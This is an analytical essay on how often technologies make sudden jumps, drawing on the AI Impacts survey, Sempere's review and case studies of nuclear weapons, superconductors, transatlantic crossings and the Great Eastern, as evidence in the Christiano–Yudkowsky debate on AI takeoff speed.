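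Some of the 38 trends overlap heavily. The Pyramid of Djoser counts three times, because three of the trends for structure height are identical until much later. But double counting does not explain why the share of trends with a large robust jump is as high as 32 per cent. Grouped by subject, the trends make up 21 case studies, and 9 of those (43 per cent) contain such a jump.

### Does the survey support smoothness?

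Scott Alexander cites Grace's work to support his claim that technologies usually follow smooth curves. Grace concluded that jumps, especially large ones, are "more common than I thought previously (though still not that common)". Early in the project, many of the suggested jumps turned out not to be jumps, which she took as a sign that few existed. The team later received better suggestions, and also found jumps where they had not been looking. Their more systematic method also picked up many departures from trend that nobody would notice by eye, though Grace was unsure how much these matter.

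These results are compatible with Alexander's "usually", since 26 of the 38 trends had no large robust jump and about 86 per cent of the progress in an average trend came outside such jumps. They contradict his stronger phrase, "this is how everything always works", if "everything" includes technology. Anyone who cites the survey as evidence for continuity should also report that nearly a third of its trends contain a jump equivalent to more than a century of progress.

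That figure is weak evidence about technology in general, because the team chose trends in which they suspected a jump. AI Impacts therefore calls its frequencies a loose upper bound for similar trends. Nobody knows how loose the bound is. Paying people for examples of sudden progress will turn up more of it than a random sample would, but the size of the bias depends on how well people recognise sudden progress, and the many failed suggestions show that they are often wrong.

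Other features of the survey lower the count of jumps. The team examined many trends for only part of their history and may have missed earlier or later jumps. For seven trends, they usually had too little data to establish a long trend and mostly checked whether a single development could have been a jump. They found no jumps in these seven, and excluding them raises the share of trends with a large robust jump from 32 to 39 per cent. These effects are probably smaller than the bias from choosing suspicious trends, but they are a reason not to treat the upper bound as exact.

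### Which trends jumped

AI Impacts sorted its metrics by what they describe. A "feature" is a desirable property that is not the main purpose of the effort, such as the size of a ship. A "performance proxy" approximates that purpose, such as the amount of cotton a worker can clean in a day. The team also separated metrics for usable products from technical ones, such as the energy of a particle accelerator. The counts below include jumps that were not robust.

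| Type of metric | Trends | Jumps per trend | Trends with any jump | Trends with a large jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product features | 16 | 4.6 | 13 | 11 |
| Technical features | 8 | 1.0 | 4 | 3 |
| Product performance | 6 | 0.3 | 2 | 0 |
| All other types | 8 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |

Product features jumped far more often than measures of overall performance. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests this is because people search hard for ways to improve a measure they care a great deal about, and usually find plenty of small ones. Nuclear weapons fit this idea, since they were a huge jump in explosive power per kilogram but not clearly a cheaper way to cause an explosion. Atlantic crossings also support it, but weakly. AI Impacts found only one jump, of 10 years, between 1841 and 1909, when shipping lines competed openly for the speed record. It found five in the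 age of aircraft, when setting that record seems to have been less of a goal.

Christiano's argument depends on this pattern, since he expects gradual progress only where people are trying hard to improve the thing being measured. But the evidence for the pattern is thin. The product performance group has only six trends, and much of the average of 4.6 jumps for product features comes from overlapping trends, with structure heights alone accounting for 25 of the 88 jumps. Outsiders may also find it easier to spot a jump in something visible, such as a tower or a ship, and so suggest more trends of that type. Grace listed the effect of effort among the questions still to investigate.

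Another possible explanation is that overall performance depends on many parts, whose separate jumps average out. If this were the main reason, the simplest physical measures should be the most erratic, but Grace points out that the eight trends closest to basic physics did not jump especially often.

Jumps were also more common after 1800. Better records could explain this, because a jump is hard to establish without good data on the years before it. The rate has not obviously risen since then, and seven of the nine robust events after 1900 (moderate and large together) had happened by 1960.

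### Jumps and changes of growth rate

Fifteen of the 38 trends had at least one fairly sharp change in their rate of progress. In 14 of those, at least one such change coincided with a jump. Since only 20 trends had any jump, at most 6 of the 23 trends without a sharp change had a jump. If jumps and sharp changes are linked, a jump is a sign that progress may stay fast afterwards. Grace made this count at a glance and wanted someone to check it before relying on it.

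Part of the link probably comes from the method. The team usually recognised a new, faster trend only at its third data point, so they compared the first two points with the old rate. Suppose a metric has risen by 1 unit a year for a century and then starts rising by 20 units a year. If the next data point comes five years later, the metric has gained 100 units. By the formula, that is a 95-year jump, even though only the growth rate changed.

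The pyramids look like a case of this kind. The height of the tallest structure took seven thousand years to rise from 5 metres to 13. Then, within about a century, five successive Egyptian pyramids raised the record to 146.5 metres. The first, the 62.5-metre Pyramid of Djoser, counts as a jump of about 9,000 years, and the second as a jump of about 1,000. Grace thought the more basic event was a change in growth rate, beginning with the Pyramid of Djoser, and she did not count the second jump as robust. Even so, the Pyramid of Djoser was almost five times as tall as the previous record holder. If no buildings of intermediate height are missing from the record, there was a sudden jump in height as well as a change in growth rate.

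A series with decades or centuries between data points often can't show whether a metric passed through the intermediate levels and rates, which limits what the survey can contribute to the takeoff debate. Land speed records are much denser. When jet-propelled cars arrived, progress rose from 1.8 to 164 miles per hour a year, but the records came so close together that none was as much as ten years ahead of a single straight trend through them all. When the team divided the records into several trends, they found four jumps of 12 to 25 years ahead of trend.

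### Sempere's review of 50 technologies

Nuño Sempere, a forecaster who had also contributed to the AI Impacts project, tried to remove the selection effect. In 2020 he took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, whose editors were not looking for jumps. He read about each one, mostly on Wikipedia, and judged whether its history plausibly contained a jump. He thought 19 did, 13 might, and 18 probably did not.

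Sempere rated 12 of the possible jumps as big: aviation, nuclear weapons, petroleum, printing, spaceflight, rockets, aluminium production, radar, radio, the automobile, transistors and PCR (a method of copying DNA). That is 24 per cent of the 50 technologies. He guessed that a third of the 12 would prove large and robust if somebody measured them as AI Impacts does, which would make 4 technologies, or 8 per cent.

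A member of the AI Impacts team partly checked Sempere's ratings by comparing the eight technologies that both projects covered. Sempere had rated seven of these as plausibly big jumps and the eighth as a possible medium one. AI Impacts had found jumps in only three, all large and robust. If the same proportion held for all 12 of Sempere's big jumps, about 5 of the 50 technologies would have a large robust jump. Eight cases are weak evidence, but they suggest that his guess of 4 was reasonable and that the frequency in ordinary technologies is well below 32 per cent.

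The same researcher suspected that even this was too high for a single technology, because some of Sempere's entries, such as robotics, cover whole fields, and a jump somewhere in a field is more likely than a jump in any one part of it. Sempere sorted his list into broad and narrow entries and found big jumps in 24 per cent of each group. Medium jumps were more common in the broad group, at 29 per cent compared with 10 per cent in the narrow one.

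Sempere's verdicts also rest on looser evidence than a measured trend. The aviation entry in *Added techprior database* (Sempere, 2020) credits the Wright brothers with a big jump because they were more analytical and capable than anyone before them. AI Impacts measured airspeed records from 1903 onwards and found a single jump of 19 years, in 1956. The two results are compatible because one concerns the start of powered flight and the other the speed of aircraft once they existed. Sempere admitted that somebody with his interests might see jumps too readily. He also thought that AI Impacts erred in the other direction by leaving out jumps that probably happened but have poor data, such as the fall in book prices after the invention of printing, which is not on the list of ten.

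### Gwern's objection

The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen responded to Sempere that the distinction between continuous and discontinuous progress is almost useless for thinking about AI risk. He argued that a historian with enough archival material, hindsight and variables to choose from can make any development look continuous. Coronavirus cases also followed a smooth curve. A few specialists may have watched a number climb for weeks or years without knowing how important it would become, which did not help everybody else. Gwern proposed asking whether the effects were abrupt for other large groups and for how they made decisions. For example, progress in shipbuilding might look gradual in European records, but he doubted that it seemed gradual to the Aztecs or to Tokugawa Japan.

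Sempere replied that he had not been straining to find continuity. He counted radar as a jump because it developed so fast, even though it improved through several versions during the Second World War. He added that radar had affected the enemy's decisions, since German submarines became much less effective once the Allies deployed it. If he had been explaining jumps away, the true number would be higher than 12 in 50. He conceded that some of the criticism might apply to AI Impacts.

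The reply answers the charge of bias in Sempere's own count, but it does less to answer Gwern's point about which measure matters. That point resembles Kokotajlo's argument about European power in 1700. A country can lose a war to a technology that improved in small steps if it learns of those steps too late. Testing for that kind of abruptness would require data on what rivals expected and how long they took to respond, which neither survey collected.

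## Nuclear weapons and high-temperature superconductors

Two of the ten events behind the large robust jumps in the AI Impacts survey came soon after discoveries in basic physics. Chemists found in 1938 that uranium atoms can split, and less than seven years later the United States exploded the first nuclear weapons. In 1986 physicists found a ceramic that carried electric current without resistance at a record temperature, and a year later a related ceramic more than doubled that record. Even Christiano writes in *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* that the arguments for a jump are far stronger for nuclear weapons than for any other technology.

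### From twice the power of TNT to 4,500 times

The usual measure of an explosive's power is its relative effectiveness, the number of kilograms of TNT needed to match one kilogram of the explosive. Grace reports that chemical explosives rose from about 0.5 to about 2 on this scale over roughly a thousand years, and that the first nuclear weapons reached around 4,500.

AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* treats the earlier progress as exponential and finds a jump of about 7,000 years. The rounded figures give a similar answer:

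$$g \approx \frac{\ln(2/0.5)}{1000} \approx 0.00139, \qquad J \approx \frac{\ln(4500/2)}{0.00139} \approx 5{,}600 \text{ years}.$$

Rounding the earlier period to a thousand years accounts for more than half of the gap between the two answers. If the period instead runs from the invention of gunpowder, in about 800, to 1942, the estimate rises to about 6,400 years.

On a straight-line trend, explosives had been gaining only 0.0015 units a year, so a gain of nearly 4,500 units would have taken 3 million years. That is absurdly long, so the exact number of years means little, but the jump is enormous on any reasonable trend. AI Impacts tried two alternatives to its main trend, and both gave more than three thousand years. The comparison slightly understates the bomb's advantage, because the bomb's weight includes the casing and machinery, while the chemical figures count only the explosive.

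The growth rate also increased. Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, estimates that the best weapons of 1960 were 5 million times as powerful as TNT by weight. Power by weight had risen another thousandfold in 15 years, doubling about every 18 months, compared with about every 500 years for chemical explosives.

### What the bombs cost and what they destroyed

Energy per kilogram matters to someone who has to carry a bomb. Someone who has to pay for it may care more about energy per dollar, and AI Impacts found no clear jump in that:

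| Explosive | Cost per ton of TNT equivalent, 2014 dollars |
|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, about 1920 | 5,600 |
| TNT, about 1920 | 10,500 |
| Early atomic bomb, cost of making one more | 16,800 |
| The nine atomic bombs built by 1946, including development | 111,000 |
| American plan of 2013 for 3,000 weapons | 400 |

These numbers are rough. The prices of TNT and ammonium nitrate come from a 1918 congressional hearing. The figure of $25 million, in the dollars of the time, for one more atomic bomb comes from an anecdote about an admiral who told the pilot of the Nagasaki mission to make sure they got their money's worth. The nuclear figures cover whole bombs and the others only the explosive filling, which makes conventional bombs look too cheap. There is also no long price series from which to calculate a trend. Still, if early nuclear weapons were no cheaper per unit of energy than TNT,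 their introduction brought no sudden fall in cost, and the large saving came later.

A bomb's energy is also a poor measure of how much it destroys. The radius of a blast grows roughly with the cube root of its energy, so the area it flattens grows with the two-thirds power. Our World in Data's *Estimated explosive power of nuclear weapons deliverable in first strike* (2026) counts small warheads more heavily relative to their energy because they do more damage per unit of energy. It puts the Nagasaki bomb at 21,000 tons of TNT. By the two-thirds rule, that bomb flattened about as much ground as 760 well-spaced one-ton TNT bombs would have. It weighed a little under 5 tons, so ton for ton it was about 160 times as destructive as TNT, although it released about 4,500 times as much energy.

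American bombers were already destroying cities before the atomic bomb. On the night of 9–10 March 1945, about 280 of them dropped some 1,700 tons of incendiaries on Tokyo, burned about 16 square miles and killed roughly 100,000 people. A comparable number died at Hiroshima, where a single aircraft dropped one bomb.

Christiano compared the cost of firebombing with that of nuclear bombing. He used a thesis's estimate that firebombing cost about £5,000 per person killed, which he tentatively converted to $10,000. He assumed that each nuclear weapon would kill about 100,000 people. Killing that many by firebombing would have cost about $1 billion. The Manhattan Project, which developed the bomb, cost about $2 billion in the money of the time, so nuclear bombing matched firebombing after roughly two bombs. (At the wartime exchange rate of about four dollars to the pound, firebombing cost twice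 what he assumed, and one bomb would have been enough.) He thinks nuclear bombing was about ten times cheaper by 1950, when the United States had more than a hundred weapons.

On these figures, nuclear weapons went from parity to a large advantage in about five years. That was very fast for an economy that took some 20 years to double, though not instantaneous. AI Impacts points out that the cost of delivery may have fallen more abruptly than the cost of the explosive, because aircraft and crews seem to have cost much more than the bombs they carried. This would be an exception to the survey's tentative finding that progress is smoother on the measures people care about most.

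Readers of Christiano's post disagreed about whether cost was the right measure. One argued that conventional bombing had delivered more destructive power in total, but over whole campaigns, while each atomic attack took a single mission. He suggested measuring the time it took to destroy a target. Another replied that the early bombs were so heavy that only large, slow aircraft could carry them, and that a prepared enemy might have shot these down. The United States also still had fewer than a hundred bombs in 1948, because producing the uranium and plutonium was a huge industrial task. A military planner might therefore have dated the great change to 1945, or to several years later, when there were enough bombs to decide a war.

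### Why there were no feeble nuclear bombs first

In *What's up with nuclear weapons?* (2015), Grace argues that explosive power rose abruptly mainly because no energy source falls between chemical fuels and nuclear materials in energy per kilogram. TNT stores 4.6 megajoules per kilogram, and compressed hydrogen, the richest chemical fuel in her comparison, stores 142. The weakest nuclear source, the radioactive decay of tritium, gives about 580,000, and uranium in a suitable reactor gives about 80 million. The Nagasaki bomb released about 0.03 per cent of the energy available in an equal weight of uranium, yet it was thousands of times as powerful as any chemical explosive of the same weight.

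The gap doesn't fully explain the jump, because the first version of a new technology often falls well short of what the technology can do. The first jet cars to break the land speed record were only a little faster than their rivals, although jet engines allowed much higher speeds than piston engines. Grace therefore added a second cause. A nuclear explosion needs a critical mass, which is enough fissile material close enough together to sustain a chain reaction, and she thought this ruled out weak first attempts.

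The jump in nuclear weapons was in explosive power per kilogram. A reader objected that engineers can make very weak nuclear weapons, which is true in terms of total power. Poor-quality plutonium tends to blow itself apart before releasing much energy, and the American Davy Crockett of the early 1960s yielded only about 10 tons of TNT. But its warhead weighed about 23 kilograms, so it was still over 400 times as powerful as TNT by weight.

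Grace had given another reason a month earlier why critical mass matters less than it seems. Nobody knew that concentrating uranium was important until the discovery of fission in 1938. Even if the power of nuclear weapons had risen gradually from then until 1945, with weak versions along the way, each of those seven years would still have brought roughly a thousand years of progress at the old rate.

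The Manhattan Project's enormous budget is a third possible cause. The project cost roughly 1 per cent of a year's American GDP, spread over a few years. But Grace argues that if governments had spent a little on nuclear weapons every year for centuries, they would have had no weapon for a long time and then a very powerful one. The spending made the jump happen sooner but not much larger. About half of the project's total cost went on enriching uranium by several methods in parallel to save time.

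Nuclear weapons received so much money at once partly because people recognized late that they were possible. A common argument for gradual progress is that people start a project when it first becomes worth its cost, so if a project is a bargain this year, somebody would have started it last year, when it was already a fair deal. Nobody did this with nuclear weapons because even physicists generally thought them impossible until a few years before 1945. By the time governments took the idea seriously, it was already worth a sizeable share of national income, especially to countries at war.

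The energy gap seems to be the most important of these causes, because it sets the size of the jump regardless of the budget or the date. Late recognition and the war explain why the whole change took less than seven years. Christiano also accepts the energy gap, and adds that nuclear weapons are hard to make cheaper by making them weaker or less reliable, so there was no market for an inferior version. He therefore thinks that expecting gradual progress in general never gave strong reason to expect it in this case. He also notes that nuclear power does not seem to have been a major jump, although it uses the same physics. Power station operators care about the price of electricity and very little about the weight of the fuel.

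### The neutron argument about self-improving AI

Yudkowsky uses nuclear physics to make a different point, about self-improving AI. Christiano had written that AI will be mediocre at improving itself before it becomes great at it, so progress should speed up smoothly. Yudkowsky answered that feedback loops don't work that way, and gave the example of a nuclear reactor.

When an atom splits it releases neutrons, and some of them split further atoms. The multiplication factor $k$ is the average number of neutrons in the next generation for each neutron in this one. After $n$ generations, a starting number $N_0$ has become

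$$N_n = N_0\,k^n.$$

With $k$ at 0.999, only about 0.00005 of the starting number of neutrons is left after 10,000 generations. With $k$ at 1.001, there are about 22,000 times as many as at the start. The builders may have added only a little uranium between these two states, and a chart of $k$ would show a small, smooth rise, even though the neutrons go from dying out to multiplying rapidly.

Grace distinguishes this kind of abruptness from the jump in the power of explosives. Chemical explosives also work by chain reactions, and the jump came from the move to a much larger source of energy, which has no obvious counterpart in AI. So the 7,000-year jump is not evidence for Yudkowsky's argument, which depends on whether AI research has a threshold like the one at $k=1$.

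Even a reactor gives some warning. Below the threshold, one neutron and all its descendants add up to

$$1 + k + k^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-k},$$

which is 10 neutrons when $k$ is 0.9, 100 at 0.99 and 1,000 at 0.999. If $k$ rises steadily, this total follows the same hyperbolic curve as Christiano's accelerating economy. Enrico Fermi's team, who built the first reactor in Chicago in 1942, used the rising neutron counts to predict when it would become critical. There is a mediocre stage before the great one, as Christiano says. How long it lasts depends on how fast $k$ is rising.

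Yudkowsky points out that humans went from being mediocre at improving their own thinking to being barely able to build AI in about 10,000 years, an instant by the standards of evolution. He expects the equivalent period for AI to be very short, perhaps a month or even an hour. Christiano expects it to take years, because he thinks AI will speed up AI research slightly, then significantly, then radically, with people doing less and less of the work.

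In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander doubts the comparison with neutrons. AI has no equivalent of neutron decay, he writes, so any AI that can consistently improve itself is already "critical" in some sense. He imagines Elon Musk with an immortal, editable computer for a brain. Musk would probably become superintelligent eventually, but his first breakthrough might take a year. The question is whether the second would take longer, because the easy improvements are gone, or less time, because he is now slightly smarter.

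The doubt seems only partly justified. The process could die out even if an AI kept all its improvements. If each improvement made possible another only 0.9 times as large, the total gain would level off at ten times the first one, as with neutrons. Christiano himself mentions such an argument, in which some systems "fizzle out" after a few improvements while others keep going. A threshold is therefore possible, but neutron physics can't show where it lies for AI or how quickly researchers would cross it. Alexander thinks a sudden crossing needs specific evidence. His reason is that interns already do much of the work in some laboratories while depending on a professor for the hardest problems, and an AI could presumably be useful in the same way.

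### The superconductors of 1986 and 1987

Ordinary wires resist electric current and waste some of its energy as heat. In some materials this resistance vanishes below a certain temperature, and they become superconductors. Heike Kamerlingh Onnes discovered the effect in 1911 in mercury cooled to 4.2 kelvin, or 4.2 degrees above absolute zero. The highest known temperature for superconductivity then rose by about 0.41 kelvin a year until 1986.

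John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer explained superconductivity in 1957. In their theory, known as BCS, vibrations of the crystal bind electrons into pairs, which move through the material without resistance. Heat breaks the pairs up. Physicists took the theory to mean that no material could superconduct above about 30 kelvin, and for nearly three decades the highest known superconducting temperature stayed below that.

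AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* lists four jumps:

| Year | Material | Record, kelvin | Jump, years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1941 | NbN | 16 | 14 |
| 1986 | LaBaCuO₄ | 35 | 26 |
| 1987 | YBa₂Cu₃O₇ | 93 | 140 |
| 1987 | BiCaSrCu₂O₉ | 105 | 10 |

The superconductor discovered in 1986 was a ceramic containing copper and oxygen, a surprising material for a superconductor. The discovery was more unexpected in theory than as a departure from the trend, since it beat the supposed temperature limit by only a few degrees. The large jump came the following year, when a related ceramic, YBa₂Cu₃O₇, raised the record by 58 kelvin, equal to about 141 years of progress at the old rate.

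The 140-year figure is reasonable because a straight line fits the history much better than an exponential. The record temperature rose by 0.39 kelvin a year before 1941 and by 0.42 kelvin a year from then until 1986, while its percentage growth fell by more than half. Unlike the nuclear jump, though, the superconductor jump is large only when measured against a straight-line trend. An exponential through 4.2 kelvin in 1911 and 35 kelvin in 1986 grows by about 2.8 per cent a year, which reduces the jump to about 34 years.

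The discovery set off a rush to test similar ceramics, and the record reached about 125 kelvin by 1988. Grace calls this a striking case of a new technology changing the rate of progress more than causing a single jump. She wonders why the least surprising of these ceramics came first. She guesses that there were many unsurprising ones, and that a material becomes famous only if nobody has already found a better one.

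AI Impacts puts the new rate at 5.7 kelvin a year, but this appears to depend on one material, hydrogen sulphide, which superconducts at about 203 kelvin only under more than a million times atmospheric pressure. The data run to 2015 and include it, and the average rise from 35 kelvin in 1986 to 203 in 2015 is close to 5.7 a year.

At ordinary pressure, progress nearly stopped after 1993. The record reached 133 kelvin that year and stayed there until researchers in Texas reached 151 in 2026, according to Sabine's Newsletter, which covers science news. The average rise since 1993 is 0.55 kelvin a year, not much faster than before 1986. If the record had kept rising by 5.7 kelvin a year, it would have reached room temperature in about 2021. The burst of faster growth at ordinary pressure lasted less than ten years, although in 1988 it had looked like a lasting change in the growth rate.

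Hydrogen sulphide also shows that the 30-kelvin limit was wrong even for superconductors that BCS theory describes, because crystal vibrations seem to bind its electrons too. The highest temperature at which such materials can superconduct at ordinary pressure was still an open question when Gao, Cerqueira and colleagues (2025) studied it in *What is the maximum critical temperature of conventional superconductors at ambient pressure?*, using machine learning and calculations from basic physics.

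The jump to 93 kelvin in 1987 had practical appeal because that temperature is above the boiling point of liquid nitrogen, a much cheaper coolant than the liquid helium that earlier superconductors needed. But the new ceramics are brittle and difficult to make into wire. Most hospital MRI scanners still use magnets made from a niobium alloy, a type of superconductor discovered long before 1986.

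## Atlantic crossings and the Great Eastern

Five of the ten events behind the survey's large robust jumps concern ways of crossing an ocean: two telegraph cables, an aeroplane, a missile and an enormous ship. None depended on a discovery in basic physics as recent as nuclear fission was in 1945. Aircraft, rockets and telegraphs had all existed for years before they set these records.

### The first non-stop flight

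Until 1919 the fastest way to cross the Atlantic was by ship. Shipping lines competed for the Blue Riband, an unofficial title for the fastest liner in regular service, so there are unusually many speed records from 1841 to 1909. Over those years the record rose from about 11 knots to 26, or 30 miles an hour. In June 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew a modified bomber non-stop from Newfoundland to Ireland in about 16 hours, averaging 106 knots.

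At their old rate of improvement, liners would have reached that speed in about 2270, so AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic passenger travel* (2019) counts the flight as a 351-year jump. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* (2020) also counts this jump, because the bomber could have carried weapons as easily as people.

Aircraft speed rose gradually before the 1919 jump in the speed of Atlantic crossings. In AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* (2020), the record rises by an average of 16 miles an hour each year from 1903 until its only jump, in 1956. Grace attributes the jump in crossing speed to a threshold in range. An aeroplane needed to fly about 1,600 miles to set an ocean-crossing record, and the first ones flew a few hundred feet. Speed and range both improved for 16 years, but faster aeroplanes could not affect the crossing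 record until they could fly far enough.

She tests this explanation by imagining that the Wright brothers' 1903 aircraft could have crossed the Atlantic. Its top speed was about 30 miles an hour, which the fastest liner averaged in 1909, so it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. This compares the aircraft's top speed with the liner's average over thousands of miles, so a fair comparison would probably show no lead at all.

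The effect of the wait is easy to calculate. Suppose the old method gains $a$ miles an hour each year and the new one gains $b$. If the new method would have been $J_0$ years ahead at the start, but needs $T$ years to reach the required range, the jump is

$$J = J_0 + \left(\frac{b}{a} - 1\right)T.$$

Liners gained about 0.25 miles an hour each year. Between the Wright Flyer and Alcock and Brown's bomber, aircraft gained nearly 6 miles an hour a year, about 23 times as much. With $J_0$ at 6 years and $T$ at 16, the formula gives a jump of roughly 350 years, with each year of waiting adding about 22. With no wait, aircraft would have overtaken liners when the two were about equally fast, and the record would have started rising faster without a sudden jump.

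The First World War may have delayed the first flight across the Atlantic. The *Daily Mail* had offered a large prize for the crossing but suspended it during the war. Several teams were ready to compete soon after the war ended, which suggests that aircraft might have made the crossing a little earlier.

A few weeks before Alcock and Brown's non-stop flight, an American seaplane crossed the Atlantic in stages, taking more than ten days, which was slower than a good liner. This fits Christiano's premise that a slightly worse version usually comes first. But his other premise, that the worse version has nearly the same effect, fails at a threshold like this one, because an aircraft with nine-tenths of the necessary range cannot cross non-stop.

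The flight also changed very little for ordinary travellers at first. The record concerns the fastest crossing anyone could make, but most people still crossed by ship for another thirty years. *Evolution of Powered Transatlantic Passenger Modes*, a transport geography page, dates the decline of liner services to the 1950s.

### The missile of 1957

The Soviet Union first successfully tested an intercontinental ballistic missile, the R-7, in August 1957. An airliner, the Lockheed Constellation, had set the previous speed record for carrying a military payload across the Atlantic in 1945, averaging 288 knots. AI Impacts estimates the missile's speed at about 10,000 knots, a jump equal to around 500 years of progress at the earlier rate. The speed is uncertain, but even at 5,000 knots, which the researchers consider a minimum, the jump would be about 250 years. By Grace's rough calculation,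 the time needed to send a weapon from Moscow to New York fell from about 14 hours to 24 minutes.

This threshold was stricter than the one for aircraft. A slow aeroplane can cross an ocean if it carries enough fuel. A ballistic missile burns its fuel early and then coasts like a thrown stone, so it has to be fast to go far. Ignoring air resistance and the curvature of the Earth, an object launched at speed $v$ and the best angle, 45 degrees, travels a distance

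$$R = \frac{v^2}{g},$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. To cover 1,600 miles, it needs a horizontal speed of about 7,000 knots. For the jump to have been smaller than a century, the missile's horizontal speed would have had to be below 2,314 knots, and at that speed it would have come down after less than 300 kilometres. The first ballistic missile to cross the Atlantic was therefore bound to be far faster than any aircraft of the 1950s.

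Grace thinks that someone watching the rocket trend could plausibly have predicted this jump, and the record of the German V-2 rocket supports her view. One rose to about 175 kilometres in 1944. A rocket that can climb that high when fired straight up can travel about 350 kilometres at the best angle, because its maximum height is $v^2/2g$ and its maximum range is $v^2/g$. Crossing the Atlantic at its narrowest would take about seven times that range, and so a little under three times the speed. An engineer in 1945 could have worked out that the first missile to cross the Atlantic would travel more than twenty times as fast as the best aircraft.

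The date would have been harder to predict, because there was hardly any earlier rocket trend to extrapolate. The V-2 arrived in 1942, about 120 years ahead of the trend in altitude records, although AI Impacts does not count that jump as robust. In *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, a separate study of transport records, Sempere remarks that nobody could have predicted rockets by extrapolating the speed of ships. But engineers did see where the V-2 might lead, and the first practical design for an intercontinental ballistic missile grew out of the V-2 programme, according to the encyclopedia article *Intercontinental ballistic missile*. Only people who followed rocketry could have foreseen the jump in crossing speed, about a dozen years ahead.

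Flight speed also leaves out launch preparation, which took up to 20 hours for an R-7, according to the trade site New Space Economy. An aircraft that took off as soon as the order came could have reached its target before the missile left the ground. Later missiles removed this delay, so the military advantage grew over several years, while the speed record jumped in a single test.

### The telegraph cables of 1858 and 1866

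The telegraph also existed for years before it could cross the ocean. Samuel Morse sent his message from Washington to Baltimore in 1844, but for another 14 years news from Europe still reached America by ship, in about nine days at best. The delay matters less here than it does for aircraft, which began at about the speed of a liner and built up their lead while their range was improving. The telegraph was much faster than a ship from the start because it sent an electrical signal instead of carrying paper, so the first working ocean telegraph would have been a jump whenever it came.

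The first cable began carrying messages in August 1858. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* (2020) measures it as a jump of 2,085 years for a message of 140 characters, a length the researchers chose "somewhat arbitrarily". The result depends largely on this choice, because a ship takes the same time to carry one word or a whole book, while a telegraph operator has to send a message letter by letter. Queen Victoria's 98-word greeting to President Buchanan took about 16 hours, or nearly ten minutes a word. Grace calculates that at that rate, any text of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship.

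The effective speed of the cable was about 455 knots for 140 characters, compared with 14 knots for the fastest ships. If the sending time grows in proportion to the length of the message, the jump shrinks quickly:

| Length of message | Effective speed, knots | Jump, years |
|---|---|---|
| 140 characters | 455 | 2,085 |
| 280 characters | 228 | about 1,000 |
| 1,400 characters | 46 | about 150 |
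| 4,200 characters | 15 | under 5 |

The jump disappears at a shorter length here than in Grace's calculation because the table compares speeds, which does not account for the cable's shorter route. Ships sailed between New York and London, while the cable ran only from Ireland to Newfoundland.

The cable did not work at a steady rate. Conversable Economist's *When Information Flows Became Fast* (2018) reports that the first official message, a 14-word blessing, took about 17 hours. At that pace, even some messages shorter than 200 words would have arrived sooner by ship. The insulation was deteriorating, and after about six weeks the cable failed completely.

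Messages went back to travelling by ship for eight years. The businessman Cyrus Field, who led all five attempts to lay a cable, could not raise enough money for another try until 1864. In 1865 the new cable snapped after his team had laid more than a thousand miles. The 1866 cable lasted, and it was nearly 80 times as fast as the first. A ship would have been faster only for a text as long as a book, so the choice of message length hardly matters when comparing the second cable with ships.

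AI Impacts measures the 1866 cable as a jump of 1,335 years, but it counts the failed 1858 cable as part of the earlier trend. If the trend includes only ships, the only service running between the two cables, the jump is more than 160,000 years. A figure that large shows at most that ships would never have caught up.

Both jumps were in the time a short message took to arrive. The total amount of information that telecommunications could carry, and the distance they could carry it, rose without a jump. Long messages could also remain slow for other reasons. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, according to an account Sempere quotes, the United States needed nearly twelve hours to receive and decode a 3,000-word message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev.

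### How far ahead was the *Great Eastern*?

The steamship *Great Eastern*, designed by the British engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel and launched in 1858, was 211 metres long and about six times as large by volume as any other ship afloat. Its hull was made of iron, because a wooden ship of the time could not have been built that large. The longest wooden warships were about 102 metres, half its length, and already strained at their seams.

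AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) compares the *Great Eastern* with the largest warships of the British Royal Navy, because there is no long record of the largest ships of every kind. By an old measure of cargo capacity based on length and width, the largest warships grew from 1,522 tons in 1637 to 3,853 tons by 1855. The *Great Eastern* measured 22,990 tons, which put it 416 years ahead of an exponential trend. By displacement, the weight of water a ship pushes aside, it was 407 years ahead.

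The naval record is a better substitute for the record for all ships than it might seem. The largest ship in the world is always at least as large as the largest warship, and in 1855 the largest ship, the liner *Persia*, was only about 4 per cent larger than the largest warship. The record for all ships therefore cannot have risen much faster than the naval one over the whole period.

This argument works for the average growth rate over two centuries, but civilian ships could still have been growing faster in the last few decades of that period. The Great Ocean Liners' *The Evolution of Size* lists the gross tonnage (a measure of internal volume) of Brunel's two earlier steamships as 1,340 for the *Great Western* of 1838 and 3,270 for the *Great Britain* of 1845. At that growth rate, his ships would have reached the *Great Eastern*'s 18,915 tons in about 1859, almost exactly when he built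 it, even though it was four centuries ahead of the navy. Two ships are very weak evidence of a trend, and the size of the *Persia* shows that other builders were not following it.

### The fitted curve decides the answer

The warships themselves did not grow exponentially. Their growth rate kept rising, and their capacity closely fits a hyperbola,

$$\text{tonnage} = \left(\frac{1}{c \cdot \text{year} + d}\right)^{1/3},$$

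where $c$ and $d$ are constants and $c$ is negative. This is the same kind of curve that Roodman fitted to world output, but much steeper, because each doubling in size makes the growth rate eight times as high. Infinite size arrives in about 1869.

On this curve the *Great Eastern* was only 11 years ahead by capacity, or 13 by displacement. That lead could hardly have been larger, because the curve would have reached 22,990 tons less than a month before it reached infinity. A ship ten times as large would also have been about 11 years early. Near the hyperbola's end date, a ship's lead in years therefore doesn't show whether it was extraordinary or a modest improvement.

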